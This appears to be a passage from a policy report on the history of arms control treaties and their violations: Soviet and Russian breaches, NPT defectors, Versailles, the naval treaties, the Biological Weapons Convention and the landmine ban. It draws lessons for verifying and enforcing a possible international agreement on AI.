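Nuclear arms control provides the longest record of rival states keeping and breaking limits on a technology. Dodge and Hochberg say the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had an extremely poor record of complying with arms treaties, and the history mostly supports them. But a breach doesn't by itself give the cheater a military lead, and several of the best-known breaches brought little or no benefit. The United States also defected, usually by openly withdrawing from treaties.

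### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. The reasoning was that if neither superpower could shield its territory, neither could expect to attack first and survive the retaliation. Each side could have two defensive sites with 200 interceptors in total, which a 1974 protocol cut to one site and 100, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Interceptors are small enough to hide, but the radars that guide them are enormous and take years to build, so the treaty restricted radars too. A country could build large early-warning radars only along its borders and facing outward, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989) explains. There, they could warn of an attack but were badly placed to direct a defence of the interior.

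Neither country had inspectors on the other's soil, so each relied on satellites. In July 1983 an American satellite spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 465 miles from the nearest border and pointed across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that the radar had been under construction for several years and was due to start working in 1987. The satellites had missed the start of construction, but the United States still had about four years' warning. The Christian Science Monitor's 1985 commentary *Krasnoyarsk radar* points out that the negotiators wrote the treaty so that cheating would be visible long before it mattered militarily.

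Moscow took another six years to admit the breach. The Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 and a definite one in February 1985, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space. But in a December 1986 note, later published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the antenna faced the wrong way and contradicted the treaty.

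Americans disagreed about how serious it was. Michael Rühle, a NATO official writing in a personal capacity for Asia Times, says that Democratic members of the House who visited in September 1987 found a building without its electronics and concluded that the radar broke the letter of the treaty but not its spirit. In July 1988 Reagan's national security adviser told him in the *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* that his advisers were still split over whether to declare a "material breach", which can entitle the other side to suspend a treaty under international law.

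Withholding something the Soviet Union wanted seems to have worked. The United States refused to conclude a treaty on strategic weapons until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Soviet builders stopped work in October 1988. A year later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told his parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty. The Soviet Union never finished it, so the breach did the United States almost no military harm. But both countries lost time in other negotiations, and the Soviet Union lost a great deal of money.

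Shevardnadze also implied that the Soviet military had misled the country's civilian leaders about what the radar was for. If so, a promise between two leaders may not be enough, because either of them could be wrong about what his own armed forces are doing. Soviet motives are still unclear. Rühle thinks the radar might have been the start of a nationwide defence, or the military might have chosen the site to save money. The uncertainty mattered less because the rule governed where a radar stood and which way it faced, and a satellite could see both.

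Moscow also made accusations. *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, a Soviet paper in the same university's collection, objects to a new American radar in Greenland. In 2000 Russia said a radar at Vardø in Norway broke the treaty too. American and Norwegian officials answered that it tracked debris in orbit, but the American radar expert Theodore Postol told The Moscow Times that it violated the treaty's spirit.

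The ABM Treaty stayed in force for more than a decade after the secret Soviet violation at Krasnoyarsk. It ended because the United States lawfully withdrew, and that withdrawal undid more arms control than the violation had. President George W. Bush wanted defences against states such as North Korea and Iran, so he gave the required six months' notice and left the treaty in June 2002. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

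### The INF Treaty and a disputed missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors observed the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept watch outside a missile factory in each country. A total ban is easier to check than a ceiling, because finding one banned missile proves a breach. But the treaty allowed inspections only until 2001.

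Russia's 9M729 cruise missile appeared after the inspectors had gone. American officials said suspicious tests began around 2008. Washington publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014, and by early 2017 it said Russia had deployed the missile. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, later said he thought Russia had disguised its tests by firing the 9M729 to long range from a fixed launcher, then to a shorter range from a mobile one. Each test would have looked lawful to anyone who didn't know that both used the same missile.

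Russia said the missile was legal because its range was 480 kilometres. It also complained that American launchers in Romania, built to fire interceptors, could fire banned cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019 and about two weeks later tested a ground-launched cruise missile, using a launcher from the same family as the ones in Romania. The test shows why Russia could make this complaint but does not prove it, since the Romanian launchers might have needed other equipment and software to fire cruise missiles.

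Of the superpower treaties, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty comes closest to giving a cheating state the military lead that sceptics fear. For more than two years, Russia deployed a missile that could reach much of Europe and that the treaty barred the United States from having. But the United States had plenty of missiles launched from ships and aircraft, which the treaty never covered, so the gap was narrower than the ban alone suggests.

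Russian cheating was only part of Washington's reason for leaving the treaty. China had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. The United States was therefore forgoing missiles that both rivals had.

### New START without inspectors

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side can count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads on a missile. The treaty therefore required declarations and inspections, which the U.S. Department of State's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes. Twice a year, each side declared its warhead numbers, base by base. During an inspection, the hosts had to say how many warheads were on each missile at the base. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted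 its warheads.

They could do this for up to ten missiles a year. If a country had hidden extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles. If it had cheated on only one missile in a hundred, the chance would have been about 10%. The inspections were therefore good at deterring widespread cheating but poor at ruling out cheating on a few missiles.

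By February 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons. Both governments had halted inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19, and in 2022 Russia refused to restart them. On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said Russia would return only if Washington stopped supporting Ukraine and if Britain and France joined arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*.

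Both sides then limited the damage. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia stopped sending data and notifications but promised to stay within the treaty's limits, and kept announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States withheld its own data and closed its bases to Russian inspectors but also kept announcing launches, according to the U.S. Department of State (2023). The United States could match the breach without building anything.

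Russia announced the suspension, so Washington knew about it at once. It was harder to detect any breaches the suspension might conceal. In September 2022 Russia had declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association. The State Department had high confidence that Russia did not go far above the limit in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. Even so, the department concluded that Russia's violations did not threaten US national security.

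The size of the arsenals helps explain that conclusion. Russia and the United States have around 4,000 warheads each, according to The Independent's *Trump rejects Putin’s offer to extend New START nuclear treaty*. Thirty extra Russian warheads would exceed the limit by 2%, but they wouldn't let Russia destroy American submarines at sea, so they wouldn't protect it from retaliation.

### What has replaced New START

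New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no binding limit has replaced it. Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its central limits for another year. Trump first called this a good idea, then rejected it and asked for a better treaty. According to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, the administration disliked that the treaty didn't cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which far outnumber those of the United States, and didn't include China.

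China refuses to join, and its disarmament ambassador said in February that Russia and the United States should cut first. The Independent puts the Chinese arsenal at about 600 warheads, so a common ceiling of 1,550 would not constrain China for years. A freeze at current numbers would keep China behind, much as capping AI chips at current stocks would.

An informal limit may have survived for a while after New START expired. Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament in February that Russia would respect the old ceilings as long as the United States did. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned senators that Russia could add warheads faster than America if the two began to race. That risk gives Washington a reason to hold back even without a treaty. But nobody is inspecting, so each side has to guess at the other's numbers. In August, six months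 after the expiry, a source told Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject.

Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November and approved a joint declaration, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The last of its four points repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration sets no limit on nuclear weapons and doesn't mention reducing or even freezing arsenals, although Trump said at the meeting that they would explore the potential for arms reduction.

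Daryl Kimball's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026) calls this useful but "woefully insufficient". It points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022 that at least named disarmament as a goal. The five have also held a formal nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. In December there were still no negotiations on a new treaty.

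### Three ways to defect from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons but commits them to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they aren't diverting nuclear material to make them. In return, these members get access to civilian nuclear technology. Iraq, North Korea and Iran each broke these rules in different ways.

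Iraq stayed in the treaty and cheated. For most of the 1980s its scientists worked on enriching uranium for a bomb, partly at a research centre where IAEA inspectors regularly checked the material Iraq had declared. The inspectors had no right to look elsewhere, so they missed the enrichment work. Other countries learned the scale of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, about nine years after the secret work began. The cheating harmed Iraq's neighbours less than it might have, because Iraq had not yet built a bomb.

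The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. The shock probably also made U.S. officials more willing, before the 2003 war, to treat Iraq's later obstruction of inspectors as a sign of guilt.

North Korea was caught cheating early and later left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 1992 it let inspectors in, and within months their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, until the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the deal collapsed. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and it tested a bomb in October 2006.

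Detection worked fairly well, but enforcement failed. Bombing North Korea's reactor risked a war in which its artillery could have devastated Seoul, and China was unwilling to let sanctions bring down the North Korean government. South Korea and Japan kept to the treaty and now live beside a hostile nuclear power. This is the largest lasting harm that a nuclear defector has done to states that complied. American promises to defend them reduce that harm, but if the United States fell behind China in AI, no outside power could make it a similar promise.

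Iran has stayed in the treaty while moving closer to a bomb. It hid enrichment work from the mid-1980s until an opposition group exposed a large underground plant at Natanz in 2002. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and much closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year.

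The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 anyway, because he thought the deal too weak and too short, and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then began to exceed them step by step. By 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment sites. Inspectors detected each of Iran's breaches quickly, but the first state to defect was the United States, which had most wanted the limits.

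### The states that gave up the bomb

Most states that have considered nuclear weapons don't have them today. Sweden and Switzerland studied building a bomb and dropped the idea. South Korea ended a secret programme in the 1970s under heavy American pressure. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them, and joined the NPT in 1991. Inspectors then went through its records to check that no material was missing. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet warheads on their territory to Russia in the 1990s.

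Some states that gave up nuclear weapons or weapons programmes were later attacked. Libya abandoned its programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials have cited this as a reason to keep their own weapons. Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and in return Russia promised in 1994 to respect its borders. Russia then seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded in full in 2022. Moscow had kept operational control of the warheads, so it isn't clear that Ukraine could have used them as a deterrent. Still, a government deciding whether to give up an AI capability would notice that the promises made in return did not hold.

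These states stopped for different reasons, and the treaty was often not the main one. South Africa's government saw the Soviet threat fading and apartheid ending. South Korea feared losing its American ally. The NPT gave them a recognised way to prove that they had stopped, and its role in that is clearer than its role in their decisions to stop.

### Whether Atoms for Peace spread the bomb

Dodge and Hochberg argue that agreements on dual-use technology can spread the capability they are meant to contain. Their example is Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed in December 1953. Under the programme, the United States and other suppliers would share civilian nuclear technology, and a new international agency, which became the IAEA, would promote peaceful uses. Dodge and Hochberg say that technology and trained people from this period "occasionally" ended up in weapons programmes.

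India took the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s. The United States had provided heavy water to run it. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, but the deal gave nobody the right to inspect it. India, which had never signed the NPT, called the test a peaceful explosion.

Statistical studies disagree about how typical India is. Matthew Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that states with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He suggests that a civilian programme makes a secret military one easier to detect and gives the state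 more to lose from sanctions. The findings are partly compatible, because Fuhrmann counts agreements to provide help, many of them for research and training, while Miller looks at power programmes.

The claim therefore holds in the modest form in which Dodge and Hochberg first put it, but it doesn't support their broader conclusion that such frameworks spread dual-use technology instead of constraining it. India received help with its reactor without inspections, and the NPT later tied such help to inspections. For AI, the precedent is a reason for caution about bargains in which a leader shares its technology, as in Stafford and Trager's model, or shares access to computing clusters. A limit on training runs would not carry this risk if it involved no such sharing.

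### High compliance and the selection problem

About 190 states belong to the NPT, and only a handful have broken their promise not to seek weapons. This record may be weak evidence that the treaty works, because states that never wanted a bomb would comply anyway. If 95 out of 100 members never wanted one, compliance would be at least 95% even if the treaty had no effect.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway. A "deep" agreement, which requires a large departure from what states would do without it, gives its members more reason to cheat and so needs stronger enforcement. A good record of compliance with treaties that require little is therefore poor evidence that states would comply with a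 deep one.

New START looks fairly shallow on this measure. In its first declaration, in 2011, Russia reported 1,537 deployed warheads, which was already under the limit, so it could keep most of its promise by doing nothing. The United States declared 1,800 and had to make cuts, though it had many more warheads than it needed for deterrence. The INF Treaty was much deeper, since it required both countries to destroy an entire class of working missiles, and both complied for roughly twenty years.

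Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to separate the NPT's effect from this kind of selection. They compared how often states pursued nuclear weapons in years when they had ratified the treaty and years when they had not. They also estimated how inclined each state was to join, to compare members with non-members that had similar preferences. States that had ratified were still less likely to pursue weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu conclude that selection explains part of the difference, but that the treaty did curb the spread of nuclear weapons.

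This is probably the best statistical evidence that a nuclear treaty has changed what states do. But few states have ever pursued the bomb, so a few cases can change the result, and no one can directly observe what a government privately wants. The study also provides little evidence about treaties between superpowers. Most NPT members are small or medium-sized states that depend on others for trade or protection, and the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted them to stay non-nuclear. An AI agreement would have to restrain the two strongest states, with no stronger state to pressure them.

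By this standard, a hotline for AI incidents is a shallow agreement. MIRI's proposed halt would be one of the deepest that great powers have ever made, and it would need correspondingly strong enforcement.

### Why some treaties survived cheating

Discovery was slow in most of these cases. What varied was how much time remained afterwards.

| Breach | From its start to discovery | From discovery to a usable weapon |
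|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | About 4 years | Never finished |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | About 6 years to the public accusation | About 3 years |
| Iraq's secret enrichment | About 9 years | No bomb |
| North Korea's plutonium | 1 to 3 years | 14 years to the first test |
| Iran's hidden enrichment | About 17 years | No known bomb |

Because a half-built radar was useless, the ABM Treaty could survive a violation that was discovered four years late. An AI treaty would have this protection only in part. Large data centres are slow to build and hard to conceal, so a limit on new ones would give some warning, as the rule on radars did. But a state that already has the chips needs only months for a training run. If a treaty let states keep their chips, a four-year delay in detecting violations would be far too long. Whether inspectors could do better depends on methods that are still largely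 untested.

Even when weapons took a long time to build, a treaty could fail if no country had enough leverage to respond to a breach. Washington had leverage over Gorbachev because it could withhold a strategic arms treaty he wanted. It had less to offer or threaten in the INF dispute, when relations were already bad and Russia was under sanctions over Ukraine. In AI, chip controls might give Washington similar leverage over China, which has less to withhold in return. Gorbachev was also unusually willing to admit a Soviet mistake, and a treaty cannot ensure that other leaders will be.

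The NPT outlasted three defectors because it was still useful to its other members. After North Korea built a bomb, for example, Japan still had an interest in South Korea remaining non-nuclear. When one side defects from a treaty between two countries, there are no other members who would still benefit. The INF Treaty also became less useful to the United States as China, which wasn't a party, built more missiles. A frontier AI agreement would resemble the INF Treaty because defection by either the United States or China would remove most of its value, and a capable state outside the agreement could gradually do the same.

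New START's limits also held up without inspectors because a small excess was harmless. Whether a small breach of an AI limit would be harmless is disputed. If military advantage grows steadily with computing power, a training run slightly over the limit gives the cheater only a slight advantage, and its rival can tolerate some uncertainty, as Washington could in 2024. If one run could produce a system that escapes control or lets its owner disarm a rival, a single undetected breach might be decisive. That risk leads people to want a very strict AI treaty, but it also makes nuclear history less reassuring about whether such a treaty would work.

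## What naval, biological and landmine treaties show

Missiles are easier to limit than AI because they have one purpose and change slowly. Four other agreements dealt with situations more like AI in at least one respect. After the First World War, the victors tried to disarm a German industry that also made civilian goods. The naval treaties between the wars limited warships, whose design was changing quickly. The biological weapons ban covers weapons made in the same kinds of laboratories and fermenters as vaccines. Landmines are simple, but Russia, China and the United States never joined the ban on them, so some members had an armed neighbour that had not agreed to give up mines.

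### Versailles: known cheating and no response

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from having tanks, submarines, chemical weapons or an air force. The victors gave themselves inspection powers that no AI negotiator could expect. Fred Tanner explains in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, a study from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, that Allied officers could go anywhere in Germany at any time, and that Germany had to pay for the visits. They made 33,381 visits by 1927 and paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of any hidden material they helped to find.

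Dual-use goods still caused trouble because the treaty didn't define war material, so officers had to decide case by case about items such as sporting rifles. Inspections also began too late to establish how many weapons Germany had at the start, which led to arguments about how many it had already destroyed. And the inspectors had no authority outside Germany, while the German military used sites in the Soviet Union to work on tanks at Kazan and poison gas at Saratov, and to train pilots at Lipetsk. An AI agreement would have a similar gap if a member could train a forbidden model on chips in a country that hadn't joined.

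The Allies still learned a good deal. TIME's *Foreign News* (1924) reported in September that inspectors had found no trace of hidden arms. A general inspection, with more than 2,000 site visits over five months, then found that Germany was breaking about 5% of the terms, including by keeping its banned General Staff and training irregular forces. The Allies published the inspectors' report in June 1925, according to the Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925). German Social Democrats exposed the work in the Soviet Union in late 1926 by leaking it to the Manchester Guardian.

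Threats had worked while the Allies were united. In 1921 they threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and Germany sped up its disarmament. By the following spring it had destroyed almost 6 million rifles and more than 13,000 aircraft. France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923 over unpaid reparations, and German resistance then stopped most inspections for almost two years. Britain increasingly suspected that France was using the inspections to cripple Germany. When the Allies changed the inspectors' voting rule from majority to unanimity in 1923, Britain gained a veto and the work slowed. A council made up of the United States and China could stall in the same way.

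In December 1925 the Locarno treaties improved relations with Germany. A British member of the inspection commission later claimed that the Allies withdrew the inspectors in exchange for the treaties, despite known violations. The commission closed in early 1927, and the Allies did nothing about the revelations in the Manchester Guardian.

It is less clear how much Germany's cheating in the 1920s helped it in the Second World War. According to UNIDIR's study, even if Germany had mobilised all its illegally trained troops, they would have been outnumbered by France's active forces alone, and they lacked heavy weapons. The secret research was more serious, because it kept German designers from falling behind in aircraft, ships and tanks. The treaty also set no limit on German military spending, which made the research easier to fund. Limits on AI may have the same weakness, because a small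 research team could preserve much of what a country needs to start again.

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's arms but left the victors free to build their own. Dodge and Hochberg cite it as a precedent for the cheating they expect from China, but Britain and France could have built as many tanks as they were willing to pay for, so no treaty gave Germany a lead by restraining them. The case better supports Dodge's point about missing penalties, though even there it is a limited guide to AI, because the victors dictated the terms and many Germans saw the inspectors as a national humiliation.

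### The naval treaties: equal restraint on unequal rivals

The interwar naval treaties restricted all the main rivals. In Washington in 1922, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to keep the total tonnage of their battleships and battle cruisers in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. They scrapped ships they were building, started no new ones for a period, and promised not to expand their fortifications on certain Pacific islands.

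Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, quotes Japanese naval officials who thought Japan would lose the building race that would follow if the conference failed. Navy minister Katō Tomosaburō told colleagues that Japan would benefit from keeping the stronger powers tied to the ratio. The United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a specialist website. In effect it traded away some of what its shipyards could have built, much as it would trade away some of its advantage in chips under an equal limit on AI. However, Congress wanted to balance the budget and might not have paid for those ships anyway.

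The competition moved to ships that the treaty covered only loosely. Navies could build any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Japan took the lead in designing them, according to the naval historian Sadao Asada, and its cruisers were faster and more heavily armed than American ones. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Limits on the largest AI training runs would probably also push armies towards small specialised models, and negotiators might take just as long to extend the limits to those.

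The Washington treaty had no inspectors. Each country told the others the size and weight of its new ships, and some lied. Japan and Italy built cruisers perhaps a tenth or more heavier than the 10,000 tons they declared, which was hard for other navies to check from outside. The extra weight allowed thicker armour or more guns. This made individual ships better but changed the naval balance much less than Japan's open departure from the treaty did. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the Washington limits ended two years later. The United States had seven years between the notice and the attack on Pearl Harbor.

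Historians disagree about how the limits had affected the naval balance by then. John Maurer argues that Britain and the United States made a serious strategic mistake in the 1930s by trying to save the treaties instead of treating their collapse as a signal to rearm. Costlow, who works at the same think tank as Dodge, collects evidence for this view. Congress was reluctant to pay for warships that might be scrapped under the next treaty, and sometimes did not fund even the ships the limits allowed. The British navy found it awkward to ask for more aircraft carriers while politicians were hoping for further cuts. Another historian Costlow quotes thinks American restraint may have tempted Japan to race.

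StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* disagrees, saying the US Navy lost ground to Japan, "but not by much". It estimates that American battleships in the early 1930s had about 173% of the firepower of Japan's, slightly more than the 167% that the 5:3 ratio would have given them. These figures leave out cruisers and aircraft, where Japan was stronger. Japan felt the limits too. On the day it accepted the ratio, Katō Kanji, a senior officer, shouted through tears that war with America had begun.

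Costlow's main conclusion, that arms control mostly confirms decisions governments have already made, also weakens the case that the treaties caused the damage. Britain had told its armed forces in 1919 to plan as if there would be no great war for ten years, and Japan couldn't afford the fleet it had planned. If he is right, much of the Western weakness came from budgets that would have been small even without a treaty. The treaties probably made the weakness worse by encouraging politicians to expect more cuts, but the slow response to Japan's withdrawal seems to have mattered more than the ratio.

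When the United States did rearm, it created a different danger by giving Japan a reason to attack soon. In September 1941 a Japanese government paper warned that the US Navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn. A state that falls behind under an AI agreement and then hurries to catch up might also give its rival a reason to use its lead while it lasts.

### A secret programme behind the Biological Weapons Convention

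Biological weapons provide the closest test of what happens when one great power gives up a weapon and the other cheats on a huge scale. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme without asking for anything in return. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. Britain, which had already given up its weapons, proposed a worldwide ban.

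*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes how American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It banned making and keeping biological weapons but gave no one the right to inspect for them.

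A few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of a biological weapons programme that had begun in 1928. It came to include 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) puts the number of people involved at 65,000. At least seven or eight plants could have begun making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. Civilian data centres could leave a state similarly ready to break out of an AI agreement.

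Western governments had grounds for suspicion from 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. They got proof only in October 1989, almost 18 years after the expansion began, when the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain. He provided evidence that satellites could not, which is some support for including whistleblower programmes in an AI agreement, although a state can't count on a defector arriving in time.

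The programme continued after the United States and Britain learned of it. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times to shut it down. Politburo records show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 and promised to abolish it, but left the officers who had run it in their posts. Russia agreed to open its military laboratories but dragged out the talks on access until they ended in 1996. Three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014, and he said there was no way to know whether they were still working on weapons.

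### What the Soviet cheating gained

The Soviet Union got surprisingly little military benefit from its large biological weapons program. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, but its stockpile still consisted of ordinary strains, not the genetically modified ones that the program had been expanded to produce. The weapons were meant for aircraft that could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of a version for intercontinental missiles. The likely targets were China and NATO forces in Europe.

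The Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons, which could do most of what biological weapons could do, and faster. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that in the late 1960s some Soviet officials saw no need for biological weapons, given the country's growing nuclear strength. Secrecy further reduced the biological weapons' value. Because the programme was about to become illegal, it was kept more secret than the nuclear one, and very few military planners knew about it. The weapons also couldn't deter a rival that didn't know they existed.

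The United States gave up weapons that its government thought had little military use. It kept its nuclear weapons and could still do defensive research, so it had little to lose from Soviet cheating, and holding back was reasonable even if Moscow was certain to cheat. Its European allies ran a greater risk, because Soviet scientists were trying to make germs that existing vaccines and antibiotics would not stop. Dodge's point about how little compliant states learn applies here, since Western governments couldn't prepare for pathogens they didn't know about. The lack of any known military harm is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was partly luck that no war broke out before 1989.

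Nixon's decision to end the American biological weapons program did not persuade the Soviet Union to end its own. Soviet scientists told interviewers that security officers had assured them the United States was still making biological weapons. The Soviet health minister visited the former American laboratories in 1972 and complained that the tour was superficial. Zilinskas thinks distrust of Nixon's decision was an important reason the Soviet program expanded.

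American agencies had encouraged that distrust. After 1969, they used a double agent to send Moscow false messages claiming that the United States had a secret programme, and they stopped in mid-1971. Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book suggested that these messages may have led the Soviet Union to make more anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg wrote that his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists had convinced him the messages made no difference to the decision to violate the convention. He added that the Politburo documents he had seen, which date from 1986 to 1992, never mention them.

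The expansion also had domestic causes that reassurance from Washington could not have removed. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money to bring Soviet genetics up to Western standards. According to several scientists, he saw that Soviet leaders would fund new weapons but not new medicines. An AI laboratory in any country could make a similar pitch to its government, whatever the rival was doing.

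This history is encouraging about AI only if secret AI would help a cheater as little as secret germ weapons did. Nuclear weapons might again limit the damage, especially if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. But they can't replace AI in espionage, cyberattacks or the wider economy. A hidden model's owner could also use it every day without revealing that it exists, whereas germ weapons stay in storage until a war begins. Being cheated would therefore probably do more harm with AI than with germ weapons.

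### Landmines and the neighbours who never signed

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. Russia, China and the United States are among the 35 states outside it, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). Members on Russia's border had therefore given up a weapon that Russia kept without violating the treaty.

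After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, five of these members left the treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five cited the increased military danger from Russia, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs said the country was leaving because of its defence needs and would be able to add mines to its defences again (*Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention*, 2025). Mines suit a small army with a long border because they slow attackers and channel them towards places where the defenders are ready.

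A state that leaves a weapons treaty needs time to rearm. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, starting this year, and Finland plans to begin making one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland will start production at least two and a half years after giving notice that it was leaving. Russia hasn't attacked any of the five, so the delay has so far caused them only some insecurity. A delay that long in frontier AI could be far more serious, unless the state had kept its chips and staff.

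Ukraine, also a member, was at war, and the treaty does not let a state at war leave. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it would "suspend" the treaty until the war ended, and the other members replied that the treaty doesn't allow this. Human Rights Watch, which helped found the campaign for the ban, reports in *Landmines* (2026) that Ukraine has since made and used new mines, including some delivered by drones, in breach of its obligations. It is hard to tell how much the ban had weakened Ukraine before the suspension, because Ukraine never finished destroying its old stocks and the United States sent it more mines in late 2024.

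The landmine treaty's rule against leaving during a war is meant to keep the ban in force when armies most want to break it. But it also gives a state that fears war a reason to leave before one starts. An AI agreement that made withdrawal very difficult in a crisis might likewise lose members as soon as relations began to worsen.

Defenders of the treaty respond mostly by citing its humanitarian results. Human Rights Watch says 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025. At least 84% of recorded casualties were civilians, and half of the civilians whose age was known were children. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, calls the withdrawals dangerous but says "they do not define the treaty", and notes that Lebanon joined during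 a conflict.

At the members' meeting in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged the departing states' security concerns, while others argued that the human harm outweighs any military use. This only partly answers Finland's argument that mines would help to defend it, since the two claims could both be true. If they are, the choice depends on how likely an invasion is and how many civilians the mines would eventually hurt. Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty.

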